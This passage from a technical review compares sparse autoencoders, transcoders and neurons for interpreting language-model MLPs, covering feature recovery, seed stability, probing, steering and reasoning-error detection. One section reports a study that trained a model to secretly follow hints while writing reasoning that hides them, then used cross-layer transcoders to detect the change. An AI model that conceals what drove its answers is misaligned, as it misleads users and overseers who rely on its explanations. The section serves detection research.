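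The researchers trained the SAE and the transcoder on the middle layer, with 8,192 latents each and 8 active at a time. For every neuron, they found the decoder vector most similar to its value vector, and they averaged these similarities:

```
score = average over neurons i of [ max over latents j of cos(value_i, decoder_j) ]
```

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The transcoder also left less of the MLP's output unexplained, with a normalised error of 0.010 compared with 0.038. The researchers then repeated the comparison with other sparsity settings, using three seeds each:

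| Sparsity setting | Similarity, transcoder | Similarity, SAE | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.068 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.036 | 0.053 |

The transcoder did better in every row, and scores hardly varied between seeds. Matryoshka training, a remedy for absorption, made recovery worse for both tools.

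On this measure, 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24, so the SAE had learned something about the true vectors. But the transcoder's recovery was far from complete. Its average of 0.709 is below the 0.8 threshold for counting a feature as recovered in Korznikov's earlier study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The transcoder's encoder vectors matched the neurons' keys less well, at 0.564.

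### Why the result is surprising

The SAE seems to have the easier task, since its input is the same signal it has to produce. The data also fit its assumptions perfectly, because each output is a sparse sum of vectors from a fixed set and the SAE has enough latents to store the whole set. The transcoder never receives the output as input, and it has to learn the keys and values together.

Korznikov and colleagues think the SAE can reach a low error with directions that are convenient for reconstruction but that the model doesn't use. The transcoder has to match the MLP's response to every input, which rules out many of those solutions. This would explain the SAE's poor similarity score, but not why its error was also higher.

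Another possible reason is that an MLP's output doesn't always reveal which neurons produced it. Consider three neurons:

```
neuron 1:   key (1,0,0)   value (1,0)
neuron 2:   key (0,1,0)   value (0,1)
neuron 3:   key (0,0,1)   value (1,1)

input (1,1,0):   neurons 1 and 2 fire   output = (1,0) + (0,1) = (1,1)
input (0,0,1):   neuron 3 fires         output = (1,1)
```

An SAE on the output receives (1,1) both times, so it activates the same latents and must misrepresent the neurons in at least one case. A transcoder receives two different inputs, so it can represent the neurons correctly in both cases. Exact matches between outputs should be rare in the real model, but near-matches should be common because there are 32 value vectors for every dimension.

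Even when the output does determine the active neurons, an SAE has to find them with one matrix multiplication and a TopK step. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical results showing that a single linear map needs a much wider layer to recover overlapping features than a slower method that searches for a sparse combination. TopK makes an SAE's encoder more capable than a linear map, so these results don't apply to it exactly, but they suggest why receiving its target as input may help an SAE less than one would expect.

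The test also favors the transcoder, which has almost the same form as the MLP when 8 latents are active and so could do nearly perfectly by copying the MLP's weights. Korznikov and colleagues note that it also won with 4 or 16 active latents and with BatchTopK, when the forms no longer match. But those changes affect only which latents stay active, and in every version both the neurons and the latents are computed by applying a single matrix to the input. In most current language models, each neuron multiplies two separate projections of the input, which a transcoder can't copy exactly.

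On Tang and colleagues' artificial data, the ranking was reversed, and the TopK SAE did far better than the transcoder. Their 1,000 features shared 768 dimensions, so they overlapped far less than the value vectors here and were easier for an SAE to separate. The transcoder's advantage may therefore depend on how much the vectors that make up the MLP's output overlap.

Korznikov and colleagues tested one layer of a very small model and didn't include an SAE on the residual stream, where most of the published failures occurred. They suggest that crosscoders may also recover features more reliably because crosscoders model a function, but they didn't train any. An ordinary crosscoder reconstructs the activations it reads, so the transcoder result gives little reason to expect an ordinary crosscoder to recover features more reliably.

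### Latents that copy neurons

Nobody has a list of true units for a large language model, but its neurons are at least real parts of it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses neurons as a reference for 13 openly available dictionaries for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Eleven are per-layer transcoders and two are cross-layer transcoders.

The MLPs in these models are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two readings of the input x:

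```
neuron = σ(gate · x) × (up · x)
```

Here σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each case corresponds roughly to its own input direction, up + gate or up − gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units. They call a transcoder latent a "neuron feature" if it is in effect a copy of a neuron, meaning that its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 (depending on the experiment) with those of the same neuron.

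In the second half of each model's layers, copies make up 4% to 31% of the dictionary but 14% to 59% of all latent activity. They account for more than half of the activity in 7 of the 13 dictionaries. They are usually less common in early layers. In Google's transcoders for Gemma 3, they are also more common in larger models. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, with the 0.6 threshold, their share of the activity rises from 58% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83% in the 27-billion-parameter one.

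Latents that copy the model's neurons are also common in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they make up at least 40% of the latents in graphs from eight of the nine dictionaries tested this way, and about 38% in the ninth.

Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Disabling those neurons cut the model's accuracy from about 94% to 24%. In an open transcoder for the same layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write to the same directions as the 28 neurons. Removing the contributions of all 87 cut accuracy to 31%.

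Of the 87 latents, 63 have decoder vectors close to a neuron's. Accuracy was 75% after removing only these 63, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The researchers regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 did far more damage than removing the 63, so the 24 probably do part of the calculation, though the model can manage without them if the 63 remain.

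A latent that copies a neuron is not necessarily a meaningful unit. In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse MLPs with 8,192. Each ordinary neuron was a mixture of about 150 sparse ones. One ordinary neuron combined words for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. If the MLPs in large models are compressed in a similar way, a latent that copies a neuron reproduces a real part of the network, but also reproduces its mixture of meanings.

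Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a language model could tell neurons apart about as well as transcoder latents when it was shown examples of their strongest activations. It did noticeably worse on neurons when the examples came from the neurons' whole range of activity.

They also found a case where a transcoder had separated a concept that individual neurons mix with others. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond. One also fires on "transparent", another on colour words in general, and the third on words that sound like "red", such as "teddy". A TopK transcoder had latents whose strongest examples all contained "red", and the decoder vector of one of these latents closely matched a weighted sum of four neurons.

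### What recurs between training runs

Paulo and Belrose had found that SAEs trained from different random seeds disagree about many of their latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same kind of test on transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders, with 64 latents active at a time, that differed only in the seed. They counted a latent as recurring if the other run had a latent whose encoder and decoder vectors both matched it with a similarity above 0.7. The last two columns follow from their counts:

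| Dictionary size | Recurring latents | Copies of neurons | Recurring copies | Copies that recur | Other latents that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 94% | 9% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 94% | 6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 94% | 5% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 91% | 1% |

About nine in ten copies recur at every dictionary size, but few of the other latents do. A dictionary 32 times larger has only slightly more than twice as many recurring latents. Their number levels off near 20,480, which is twice the number of neurons in the layer, counting each neuron once for each sign.

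An appendix repeats the test with two TopK SAEs on the output of the same MLP, also with 64 active latents and about 262,000 in total. This is close to a same-site comparison of seed stability. At that size, 4.8% of the SAE's latents have a counterpart in the other run, compared with 7.8% of the transcoder's. In the SAEs, too, copies of neurons usually recur (83%) and other latents almost never do (1.2%), although the researchers used a looser definition of a copy for that test.

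For TopK dictionaries, seed instability carries over from SAEs to transcoders. The evidence comes from one layer and two runs of each tool, so the exact difference between 4.8% and 7.8% may not hold elsewhere.

In a JumpReLU transcoder with about 262,000 latents, 67,000 recurred, compared with 28,000 in a TopK transcoder trained with the same code. Only about 13,000 of the JumpReLU latents were copies of neurons, so at least four in five of those that recurred were something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these are. Their main claim, that only neuron copies correspond stably to something in the MLP, therefore fits TopK transcoders much better than JumpReLU ones, but at least 11 of the 13 open dictionaries use JumpReLU.

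The choice between TopK and JumpReLU seems to have affected stability more than the choice between an SAE and a transcoder. This fits both Hindupur and colleagues' suspicion about the sparsity function and the difference Paulo and Belrose found between ReLU and TopK SAEs. But the JumpReLU transcoders had only about 30 active latents per token, and SAEs with fewer active latents are also more stable, so the sparsity function may not explain the whole effect.

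### Slopes and starting points

A latent could recur in every run and still misrepresent how the MLP works, so Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each showing how much one output changes when one input changes slightly. The transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of matrices, one for each active latent, and each matrix is the outer product of that latent's decoder and encoder vectors.

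The earlier example of three transcoders that perform equally well in training shows why the slopes matter. Suppose that the MLP turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, 2x₁), but x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training texts. All three transcoders have the decoder vector (0,1):

```
                    slope of the second output     cosine similarity
                    with respect to x₁ and x₂      with the MLP
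MLP                        2 and 0
encoder (2,0)              2 and 0                        1
encoder (1,1)              1 and 1                        0.71
encoder (0,2)              0 and 2                        0
```

The first output is always 0, so its slopes are also 0. The Jacobian can distinguish the three transcoders, unlike prediction error on the training texts.

In Google's transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. The latents that copy neurons reached about 0.3 by themselves, and all the other latents together reached about 0.05. Across the late layers, the MLP's most active neurons matched or beat the full transcoder when the number of neurons kept was the same as the number of active latents.

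This measure favours copies to some extent. An MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a latent that copies a neuron automatically reproduces one of those terms. But a latent that correctly combined several neurons could also contribute, and the latents that weren't copies contributed very little. The Jacobian also covers only very small changes to the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test whether the transcoder responds correctly to larger ones.

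The researchers also measured how far latents moved during training. In a TopK transcoder with about 262,000 latents, the encoder vectors of neuron copies ended up roughly at right angles to their random starting directions. The encoder vectors of the other latents had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions almost always have a similarity near 0, so these latents kept a large part of their starting direction. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most live latents moved far from their starting directions whether or not they copied a neuron.

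When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a TopK transcoder from random starting directions, 11% of its encoder vectors ended up with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron. When they started each encoder vector near a neuron's direction instead, the figure was 92%. That transcoder also reached the same loss faster and had fewer latents that never fired.

Two very different dictionaries can therefore predict an MLP's output about equally well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* raised a similar concern about partly random SAEs. A transcoder's target evidently doesn't determine most of its latents either, at least with TopK.

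### Circuits built from neurons

If so many useful latents are copies, researchers might be able to skip the transcoder and use neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues (2026) applied to MLP neurons the attribution methods that others use with transcoders. Building on this result, Shabalin and Piotrowski report that in some settings the neuron circuits were as small and as faithful as those built from learned latents.

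This conflicts with the usual reason for using a transcoder, that circuits made of neurons are too large and confusing. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse than transcoders at reconstructing MLP outputs and at replacing the MLPs. In GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues compared neurons with transcoder latents on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model has to continue with a later year. When they kept fewer than 24 units in one layer, the latents preserved this behaviour better than neurons did. With more units, the advantage disappeared abruptly because one latent raised the odds of every year equally.

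Shabalin and Piotrowski tested neurons as replacements for the full MLP in Gemma 3 4B by keeping only the most active neurons on each token and setting the rest to 0. Without any correction, this gave a larger error than always predicting the average output, and it changed the model's next-word predictions a lot. They measured this change by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

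They then trained a single matrix for each layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons:

```
corrected output = W_recon · (output of the most active neurons) + b
```

With this correction, the neurons had lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still had higher reconstruction error. The researchers conclude that some of what a transcoder captures improves reconstruction but doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

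The comparison is uneven, however, because the researchers trained the correction partly to minimize KL divergence, while the usual transcoder training minimizes only the error in one MLP's output. The result shows that a small set of neurons retains most of the information the model needs for its predictions, but a transcoder with the same extra training might do just as well or better.

Some transcoders do better than neurons on another measure, the replacement score, which is the share of the influence in an attribution graph that researchers can trace back to the input tokens instead of to errors. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's transcoders scored higher than neurons, while TopK transcoders did not.

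Given these findings, any claim about what a transcoder adds needs a comparison with neurons. On ordinary probing tasks, for instance, neurons matched or beat transcoder latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 neurons per token in such comparisons and advise against transcoders with fewer than four latents per MLP neuron.

A narrow transcoder might just be a poor copy of the MLP. To explore this, the researchers trained ordinary gated MLPs to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. An imitation with as many neurons as the original closely matched 73% of the original's neurons. An imitation with an eighth as many closely matched less than 1%, although it explained 85% of the variation in the original's output. Predicting the output well is therefore weak evidence that a narrow transcoder has found the MLP's own units.

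### What the cross-layer version adds

Almost all of this evidence concerns per-layer transcoders. In an appendix, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and measured how much each latent writes to later layers:

```
later-layer share = (squared length of decoder vectors for later layers)
                    / (squared length of all decoder vectors)
```

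If a latent's decoder vectors have a length of 3 in its own layer and 4 in the next, the next layer's share of the total squared length is 16/25, or 0.64. In the layers the researchers plotted, the more a latent resembled a neuron, the lower this share tended to be, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. In late layers, latents similar to neurons typically had a share of about 0.5, while most others had shares above 0.8.

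The researchers suggest that the cross-layer connections may not match how the original model computes, but they call this evidence preliminary. The correlation could also arise if latents correctly summarised chains of neurons in several layers. Such a latent would write to later layers, whereas an MLP neuron writes directly only to its own, so the latent might not resemble any neuron in the chain. The researchers didn't retrain the CLTs with new seeds or measure their Jacobians, so the stability results for transcoders remain untested for CLTs.

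### Why published comparisons disagree

Other comparisons can't measure the recovery of true units, so they use interpretability, reconstruction error or the effect on the model's predictions instead. Their rankings differ:

| Comparison | Signal the SAE reads | Sparsity function | Measure | Result for ordinary transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | MLP input | ReLU with L1 | Human ratings of latents | About equal |
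| Dunefsky and colleagues | MLP output | ReLU with L1 | Harm to the model's predictions | Equal or better |
| Paulo and colleagues | MLP output | TopK | Automated interpretability | Better |
| Paulo and colleagues | MLP output | TopK | Harm to the model's predictions | Worse |
| Mazur and colleagues | MLP output | ReLU with L1 | Reconstruction error | Equal or slightly better |
| Korznikov and colleagues | MLP output | TopK and two others | Reconstruction error and recovery of neurons | Better |

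Much of the disagreement about interpretability may come from which activations the SAE is trained on. Dunefsky and colleagues trained an SAE on the MLP's input so that its encoder would receive the same signal as the transcoder's. They then rated 50 random latents from each, in shuffled order and without knowing which tool each latent came from. They judged 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's interpretable, a difference small enough to be chance. More of the SAE's interpretable latents (16, compared with 6) seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

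Paulo and colleagues found a much larger difference when the SAE read the MLP's output. They scored automatic descriptions of the latents in two ways. In detection, a language model predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate it. For Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents, they found:

| Active latents | Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
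|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Fuzzing accuracy | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| 32 | Detection accuracy | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| 32 | Increase in the model's loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| 64 | Fuzzing accuracy | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% |
| 64 | Detection accuracy | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| 64 | Increase in the model's loss | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |

The transcoders' descriptions also remained accurate for weaker activations, while the SAEs' descriptions became less reliable. But an interpretability score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. If the MLP's input is easier to describe than its output, any tool that reads the input has an advantage. Dunefsky and colleagues' near-tie is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because they used a different model, a different sparsity function and human ratings of only 50 latents per tool.

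On the same model, ordinary transcoders harmed the predictions more than SAEs did, and only the skip transcoder did better on both counts. Paulo and colleagues repeated that comparison on three larger models, and the skip transcoder did better each time. They report no scores for ordinary transcoders on those models, so the evidence for their title, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, comes mostly from a version with an extra component. The skip transcoder's lower loss therefore can't be attributed to the change of objective alone.

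Dunefsky and colleagues had found that ordinary transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on the same kind of test. They tuned the learning rate on transcoders and reused it for SAEs, and they acknowledge that better settings might have let the SAEs outperform transcoders. *Gemma Scope*, which also found that transcoders did more harm than SAEs, used another sparsity function and a newer model. These studies differ in too many ways to identify one cause of their conflicting results.

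A test on an image generator avoids several of these problems. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) compared SAEs and transcoders on FLUX.1[schnell], which turns a written prompt into a picture over four steps. The model processes the image and the text in separate streams, each with its own MLPs. The researchers took the MLPs from both streams at three layers, six in total, and trained three SAEs and three transcoders on each, with different sparsity penalties. The two tools had the same architecture and training procedure and had to reproduce the same MLP output.

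In all six cases, the transcoder's error at a given sparsity was similar to the SAE's or modestly lower. That advantage is much smaller than the nearly fourfold difference in error in the Sparse Transformer. Korznikov and colleagues gave their dictionaries as many latents as the MLP had neurons, and in the main test as many latents were active as neurons. Nobody knows the right number of latents for an ordinary MLP, which may not consist of sparse units, so a transcoder may gain less there from having to predict the MLP's output.

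The choice of measure also matters. Shi and colleagues note that a feature can be easy to describe in words even if the network doesn't use it, so a good description supports a weaker claim than an intervention that changes the output. Interpretability, reconstruction and recovery of true units can therefore rank the same two tools differently, even when every measurement is correct. For example, adding latents normally improves reconstruction, but in Shabalin and Piotrowski's seed test it also lowered the share of latents that a second training run would find again.

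## Whether transcoders do better on practical tasks

Much of the poor reputation of SAEs comes from their performing worse than linear probes at detecting concepts and worse than prompting at steering. Researchers have run only some of the same tests on transcoders, and a few of the tests don't suit transcoders. Paulo and colleagues couldn't adapt SAEBench's unlearning and concept-erasure tests, because those tests require the latents to hold all the information in the residual stream at a given token.

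### Probing with latents and with neurons

Paulo and colleagues found that skip transcoders and SAEs on MLP outputs did about equally well on SAEBench's probing test, with the skip transcoders slightly ahead in later layers. The default version of this test uses only five datasets, covering language, profession and topic, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a larger test on the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had used for SAEs. They compared transcoder latents with MLP neurons in eight models, again counting each neuron as two units, one per sign. They chose the units for each probe by the same rule as the earlier study. The table shows the average AUROC over all tasks, using the best layer for each task. The last column shows the number of tasks on which either latents or neurons led by more than 0.005 when the probe used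 a single unit.

| Model | One neuron | One latent | 16 neurons | 16 latents | Tasks won, neurons to latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 | 79 to 15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 70 to 18 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 | 83 to 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 | 87 to 8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.864 | 0.819 | 0.909 | 0.890 | 79 to 15 |
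| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.861 | 0.817 | 0.906 | 0.887 | 83 to 6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.855 | 0.811 | 0.902 | 0.879 | 82 to 12 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.837 | 0.785 | 0.886 | 0.859 | 80 to 15 |

Probes did better with neurons than with transcoder units in every model. The gap shrank as the probes used more units but never disappeared, even though most of the transcoders had several times as many units to choose from.

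Some details of the method make the exact scores less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best layer by its test score, which inflates the scores on both sides. They say they kept only the most active neurons on each token, but their description of the probing procedure doesn't mention this pruning. Unpruned neurons would have an advantage, because a neuron has a nonzero value on nearly every text, whereas a latent is 0 on most.

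The comparison also left out SAEs and dense probes on the residual stream. It shows that transcoder latents do worse than units the model already has, but not how transcoders compare with the ordinary classifiers that beat SAEs.

### Phrases that a probe detects but no neuron represents

The tasks on which transcoders beat neurons were consistently about two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a test from 1,500 common phrases in web text, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and ran it on the first six layers of each model. For each phrase, they collected 1,600 examples of it, plus 800 with a different first word and 800 with a different second word.

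In Gemma 3 4B, single latents averaged between 0.96 and 0.99, depending on the layer, and single neurons between 0.85 and 0.89. With eight units, the neurons also reached 0.98 to 0.99. (Shabalin and Piotrowski's text gives the neurons a mean of 0.988, which is close to their results for eight neurons but not for one.)

They then looked up the passage of web text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. This passage contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder latents, and almost never for neurons.

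A simple example shows how neurons can score so well without representing the phrase. Suppose one neuron responds to "social" as the previous word and another to "security" as the current word:

```
                       "social" neuron    "security" neuron    sum
"social security"             1                   1             2
"national security"           0                   1             1
"social media"                1                   0             1
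```

Each neuron separates the phrase perfectly from one kind of negative example and does no better than chance on the other, so its AUROC is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A probe that adds the two neurons' activations scores 1.0, although neither neuron represents "social security".

Even a single neuron can get a perfect score while responding more strongly to something else, because AUROC depends only on how a unit ranks the examples in the test. A neuron with a value of 2 on "social security", 1 on the negative examples and 10 on recipes would score 1.0 on a test without recipes. Looking at the passage that activates the neuron most strongly would reveal this, but that check is strict, because a neuron that responds to the phrase fails completely if it responds more strongly to anything else.

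The transcoders' success with phrases also depends on their training. In Qwen 3 4B, the strongest passage contained the phrase for only 21.7% of the latents in a transcoder with Matryoshka training, and for 2.6% in a plain TopK transcoder with a similar AUROC. DeepMind's Gemma 3 transcoders had Matryoshka training too, so an SAE trained that way might also do well. Neurons don't always do badly. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which divides its MLPs into many small "experts" and uses only a few on each token, the strongest passage contained the phrase for 20.1% of neurons.

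The phrase test also affects how to interpret the results on the 113 tasks. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that the winning neurons on those tasks may merely correlate with the labels and represent something else when they are most active. A reliable correlation is enough for someone who only wants a classifier, but whether a method wins or loses on AUROC is weak evidence about which concepts the model uses.

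### Steering

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) compared how well all four types of tool steer eight small models. They measured how much each latent's average value differed between positive and negative examples, then added a multiple of those differences to the latents at every layer. They adjusted this multiple so that each tool changed the model's next-word predictions by the same amount.

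One task was to make the model's writing more positive or more negative, scored by the change in how likely a classifier thought it was to be positive. The other was to increase accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The results for GPT-2 Large were:

| Tool | Change in sentiment | Gain in TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, older design | 0.146 | 0.293 |
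| Transcoder | 0.155 | 0.332 |
| TopK SAE | 0.162 | 0.352 |
| CLT | 0.170 | 0.391 |
| Crosscoder | 0.178 | 0.412 |
| Kaneko and colleagues' own method | 0.197 | 0.498 |

Their own method trains the latents at each layer to predict the latents at the next. The ranking was the same in the two smaller GPT-2 models and in Pythia 160M. Moving from the older SAE to a TopK SAE helped more than moving to a transcoder, so comparing the transcoder only with the older SAE would have overstated its benefit.

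These scores don't show that any of the tools steers well. Kaneko and colleagues measured each gain against the tool's own unsteered replacement model, which already performs differently from the original, so a gain of 0.498 doesn't mean that the steered model beats the original by that much. Their transcoders also predicted the whole residual stream after a layer, including attention's contribution, so this isn't a same-site comparison. The main comparison also has no prompting baseline, although prompting beat every other method at steering in AxBench.

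A transcoder can also help with steering without anyone reading its latents. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to make models more willing to accept correction without making them more willing to answer harmful requests. They replaced one MLP with a transcoder and trained it so that steering would strengthen the first behaviour without changing the second. They then fitted ordinary steering methods to the new model.

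In Gemma 3 12B, one of these steering methods raised the rate of harmful answers from 10.9% to 35.0% on the original model. With the transcoder in place, the rate was 12.9%, and the model preferred answers that accepted correction slightly more often. A competing method designed to protect safety had a harmful answer rate of 26.3% on the original model. This is a practical gain over methods that use no dictionary, but the transcoder had extra training on both behaviours. Even without steering, it raised the preference for accepting correction from 73.2% to 78.2%. Yu and colleagues compared it with the original MLP, not with an ordinary MLP retrained for the same goals, so the benefit may come from the training rather than from sparse latents.

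### Detecting faulty reasoning from graphs

Researchers built transcoders mainly to trace a model's calculations, so tests of probing and steering may miss their strengths. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on a practical task, detecting mistakes in the reasoning steps that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes out before an answer. They replaced the model's MLPs with TopK transcoders and made an attribution graph for each step. They then summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many latents were active, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected. Finally, they trained boosted decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

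The baselines included measures of the model's confidence in its output, measures of how its activations change from layer to layer, and probes trained on the average activation over a step. None of them needs a dictionary. The AUROC scores were:

| Method | True-or-false logic | Arithmetic | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| Best output measure | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
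| Best layer-to-layer measure | 0.536 | 0.694 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Small neural network probe | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |

The simple probes barely beat guessing here, whereas a linear probe had detected harmful requests almost perfectly. This is the clearest case of a transcoder-based method beating baselines that don't use interpretability.

It is less clear how much the transcoders contributed. The graph summaries included the probability and uncertainty of the model's output, so the decision trees could combine some of the baselines' signals with many others. The shape of the graph also mattered least. Removing the measures of its connections and paths lowered the arithmetic score only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the statistics on the latents' values and influence lowered it to 0.883. A classifier using only the values of latents or neurons might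 therefore have done nearly as well, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test one, and they didn't test SAEs either.

The detector is also far from practical. To catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, it has to flag 37% of the correct steps. It doesn't transfer well between tasks, and after training on arithmetic it scored 0.570 on school maths problems, below the best output measure. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance. Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally demanding for routine checking and present it as a scientific instrument.

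The researchers also used the graphs to correct errors. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9, then multiplied by 7 too early. The detector flagged that step, and the researchers traced the error to an unusually active latent associated with multiplication. When they set this latent to 0, the model added the second 7 before multiplying and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a latent that was too weak. Two examples don't establish a general method, but the researchers couldn't have learned what to change from an ordinary probe's score.

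*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies similar graph measures to answers about images. The researchers compared graphs for 50 correct answers from Gemma 3 4B with graphs for 100 hallucinated ones and found that they differed on average. An average difference doesn't show how accurately one could detect a hallucination in a new answer.

### Looking for hidden use of hints

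A fine-tuned model may give reasons that have little to do with how it reached its answer. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar deliberately trained Gemma 3 1B to do this, using reinforcement learning to make it follow hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned the hints. The model's accuracy was 98% with hints and 38% without.

Singhal and Kumar then applied DeepMind's CLTs, trained on the original Gemma model, to the fine-tuned one. They inferred that fine-tuning had added something wherever the CLTs reconstructed the fine-tuned model's signals poorly. The changes were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two latents that were never active in the original model were active on every prompt they tested.

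This located changes without retraining the CLTs, but it didn't isolate the hidden behaviour. The signal specific to hints was about a tenth the size of the total change, and the CLTs couldn't distinguish reading a hint from harmless changes in format. The pattern of changes was almost identical for correct and incorrect hints (correlation 0.971), which Singhal and Kumar interpret as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of their content. But the two patterns would also be similar if most of the change had nothing to do with hints.

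Their summary of the results doesn't mention a simpler baseline, though at least two are available. One is to subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each layer to see where they differ. Another is to ask the same questions with and without hints, since the fall from 98% to 38% would immediately reveal the dependence on hints. The method doesn't use an attribution graph, so an SAE trained on the original model could serve as a detector in the same way.

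### Evidence of planning

A classifier can't show by itself what causes a model's behaviour. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses transcoder graphs to test whether Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters plan ahead. A model plans in this sense if its representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, a model that plans would continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it already represents "accountant".

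The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". In the graphs, the researchers found latents for the planned word that helped activate latents for the right article. Setting the planning latents to 0 made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the planning latents by five made "an" more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models that often failed. Multiplying randomly chosen latents didn't help.

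To test whether the "accountant" latent raises the odds of "an" directly, the researchers strengthened the planning latents while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the others could change, so the planning latents must act mostly through other latents, as the graphs had suggested.

The results on rhyming couplets were mostly negative. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and changing the latents for the rhyme sound switched it to a chosen new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so although the models represented a rhyme in advance, they rarely adjusted the earlier words to fit it.

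The random latents were a control, not a competing method. A probe that predicts "accountant" in advance wouldn't show that the model plans the word, since probes can detect information that the model never uses. The researchers note, however, that one could train a probe for the planned word and intervene along its direction, or trace the circuit with neurons. They prefer transcoders because each new task would need a new probe, and because a graph also shows the intermediate steps.

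### Better units or a different use

Marks's view that classification often doesn't need interpretability could explain why a transcoder would do worse than a dense probe, but not why its latents did worse than neurons on the 113 tasks. That comparison already required classifying with a few separate units, and the same number for both. Either neurons are better units for those concepts, or they correlate with the labels for other reasons, as the phrase test suggests they can.

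The results on graphs support tracing calculations more than they support the transcoder's choice of units. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built attribution graphs from neurons. In Gemma 3 27B, they used one to find neurons related to apology and distress, after a prompt in which a user keeps rejecting the model's answers to impossible arithmetic puzzles. They also examined eight latents in Gemma 3 4B that track the position in a line of text, which helps a model decide when to start a new line. Seven of the eight followed the activity of a single neuron. When a graph beats a probe, the tracing may therefore be the reason, and building the same graph from neurons would test this.

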